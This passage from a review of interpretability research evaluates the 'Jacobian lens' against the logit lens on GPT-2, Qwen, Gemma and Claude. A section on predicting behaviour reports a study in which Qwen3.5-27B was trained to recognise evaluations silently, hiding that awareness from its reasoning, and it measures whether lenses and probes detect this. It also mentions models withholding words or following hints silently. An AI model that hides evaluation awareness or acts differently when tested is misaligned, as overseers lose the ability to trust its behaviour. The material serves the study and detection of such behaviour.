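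Discarding the weakest 80–90% of pairs helped, but discarding the weakest 99% hurt, so the weaker pairs are not all noise. Perhaps too many of the strongest 1% involve positions that are influential whatever the text is about, such as attention sinks.

Yan and colleagues also tried to separate the lens's readout of the next token from its readout of intermediate concepts. They expected same-position pairs to carry the next token and the remaining pairs to carry the concepts. Removing the same-position pairs weakened next-token readout, but it also lowered concept recall from 18.71 to 15.02. Keeping only the same-position pairs preserved 91% of concept recall. They concluded that the two abilities are more entangled than their plots of Jacobian energy had suggested.

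Two-step questions were the exception, as recall was higher without the same-position pairs (16.75) than with only those pairs (13.28). This is roughly what one would expect if the intermediate step matters mainly for a later token, and it agrees with the result on Claude, where later positions also helped the lens.

### The failure on GPT-2

On GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did much worse than the logit lens, which it was supposed to improve on. An independent test on the smallest GPT-2 measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top prediction on 60 new prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers. Its median rank for that prediction stayed between 1 and 43, while the Jacobian lens's median rank was in the thousands in early layers. On GPT-2 Medium, the Jacobian lens did better at 1 of 23 layers, by one rank.

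A programming error is unlikely, because the code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced the averaged Jacobian, and its derivatives matched finite-difference estimates to within one part in a million. Too little text is also an unlikely cause, because refitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of the original 30 changed almost nothing.

The choice of metric explains part of the result. The Jacobian lens was also the worst of the three at predicting Claude's next token, so its lower score on GPT-2 doesn't contradict the results on Claude.

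A second measurement is less favorable to the lens. At layer 9 of the small model, the lens gave each of the next five tokens a log-probability 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did, even though its calculation includes effects on later tokens. On GPT-2 Medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the next token to 7.3 for the fifth. But this measurement still tests whether a lens predicts the text, so a lens that ranked "spider" first on the question about the animal that spins webs would score badly, because the word never appears.

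A lens can also score well on such metrics by predicting common tokens, which are often a good guess whatever the activation contains. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries, the Jacobian lens won at 7 of 11 layers, but its top predictions across all 60 prompts consisted of just nine different tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces.

In GPT-2, leaving the first 32 tokens of each sequence out of the average improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the lens still performed far worse than the logit lens. Leaving out the first tokens hardly mattered in Claude, so early positions seem to distort the average far more in GPT-2.

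The logit lens is also an unusually strong baseline on GPT-2, the model on which nostalgebraist first showed it to work. If a model's middle layers already use nearly the same directions as its output, the averaged Jacobian has little to correct and can still introduce errors.

### Reproductions on other open models

Larger open models gave better results. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation, tested two Qwen2.5 models and two Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and reports that five of six main findings replicated.

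It first measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's. In the middle layers of the smallest Qwen model, the logit lens did as well as the Jacobian lens or better. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the Jacobian lens did better, with 10.7% agreement at layer 19 compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. The Jacobian lens also did better in the middle layers of the largest Gemma model, with 11–14% agreement compared with 6–8%.

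These results suggest that model size matters, but they don't form a simple trend. In the Claude models, which are presumably much larger, the Jacobian lens predicted the next token worse than the logit lens did.

In the smallest Qwen model in *JLence*, the logit lens tied or beat the Jacobian lens on ordinary text, but the Jacobian lens did better on a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. The Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" between second and fourth somewhere in layers 7 to 13, while the logit lens ranked it in the hundreds or thousands until about layer 22. The prompt is a poor test of two-step reasoning, though, because the Eiffel Tower suggests Paris directly.

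*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a smaller difference in Minerva-7B. It used both lenses to look for prompts on which the model appeared to withhold a word it represented internally. In the later middle layers, the Jacobian lens identified 25 such prompts and the logit lens 21. The Jacobian lens also identified two or three more prompts than the logit lens in every other range of layers. There is no ground truth for these counts, so some of the extra cases could be false alarms.

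Swaps worked on all the models for which *JLence* reports them, but were not always specific. Replacing "France" with "China" changed answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Questions about Germany served as a control, since the swap should not affect them. It left them alone in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where "Beijing" had a probability of only about 0.5%. In the largest Gemma model, the swap raised the probability of "Beijing" as the capital of Germany to 72%, so the vector for "France" seems to act as a vector for European countries in general in that model.

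The claim of selectivity, that removing J-space content impairs flexible reasoning but spares routine processing, did not hold. In the largest Gemma model, removing J-space directions lowered multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for random directions. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer about the language, as in Claude, but also made it continue the passage in French.

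The ablation on this model differs from the one on Claude. *JLence* removed 40 fixed directions, while Gurnee and colleagues chose the ten most active vectors at each position. A fixed set will often miss the concepts that matter on a given prompt. For the two Qwen models, though, *JLence* chose directions separately for each input and still found no selective loss of reasoning.

Differences in the fitting text are harder to assess because Anthropic has not released the corpus it used for Claude. The public lens used in the Gemma 3 example in *J-Space* was fitted on 616 Wikipedia passages. Ten sequences were nearly enough on Claude, so the amount of text probably explains little of the disagreement, though the type of text might explain more.

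The choice of metric and the strength of the logit lens on GPT-2 probably explain most of the failure on that model. Its size may well contribute too, since a small model does less intermediate reasoning for a lens to find. Running the six prompt sets on GPT-2 would be a fairer test, but only with questions it can answer.

### Predicting behaviour

Finding a known word on a carefully written prompt is easier than predicting what a model will do. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested whether the lens can detect that a model thinks it is being evaluated. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then used the symbol to label each prompt.

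The lens was fitted on the original model, which had never learned what the symbol meant. The probabilities that the lens gave to lists of words about evaluation and deployment were added up in 22 ways. The comparison methods were ten linear probes and an activation oracle, which is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations.

The table gives the best version of each method just before the model starts reasoning. The score, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with the symbol ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

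| Prompts | Jacobian lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The Jacobian lens did best overall, but Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. The BBH scores are hard to trust because a prompt's first word, "Answer" or "Make", predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the lens's median falls to 0.657.

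The result depends heavily on the choice of words. A readout based on Anthropic's word list had a median of 0.531, barely above chance. The 0.717 is also optimistic for new prompts, because it comes from the best of 22 readouts, chosen after the scores were known.

The failure may not be entirely due to the lens. The symbol mostly tracked signs of a test question, such as a multiple-choice format, rather than suspicions about the purpose of a request, which the original model often voiced on safety tests. A list of words about evaluation could pick up both. Donnelly and colleagues nevertheless consider this an easy case, because the model relied on conspicuous cues.

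One tester used a lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when the model was silently following a hint. The lens reached an AUC of 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method that only counted the words in the transcript. The gap was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance, so the lens may have added little to reading the text.

Some of these choices can be made less arbitrary. *U-Space* (2026), which uses a Jacobian lens to predict when a model is uncertain, sets the readout layer in advance at two-thirds of the depth for every model and experiment. This prevents researchers from picking whichever layer happens to predict best.

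### Concepts the lens cannot name

Each J-lens vector corresponds to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears in a readout as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that if the readout shows only "photo", it could stand for photoperiodism or many other words.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens on 126 two-step questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The lens found single-token concepts well, but its success fell sharply as the concepts got longer, and swaps also became less effective. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens didn't help the lens find longer concepts.

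Their template lens did about equally well at every length. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not. However, the template lens sometimes skipped ahead to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does.

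Even a complete vocabulary would leave out the relations between concepts. For example, a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model has connected the number to the legs or merely represents all three concepts.

### Unreadable layers and positions

In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers lack content the model could put into words or the lens fails to read it. The J-lens vectors in these layers occupy only a small part of the available space and are nearly perpendicular to the logit lens's vectors. By 58% of the model's depth, the average cosine similarity between the two sets is about 0.7.

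The lens is probably at least partly responsible, since the R-lens could read "Japan" in early layers where the Jacobian lens could not.

Some readouts make no sense even in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these could be noise from the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that people fail to recognise. They have not measured how often such readouts occur. The six prompt sets can't be used to estimate this, because they test only whether an expected word appears, not whether the other top words are related to the computation.
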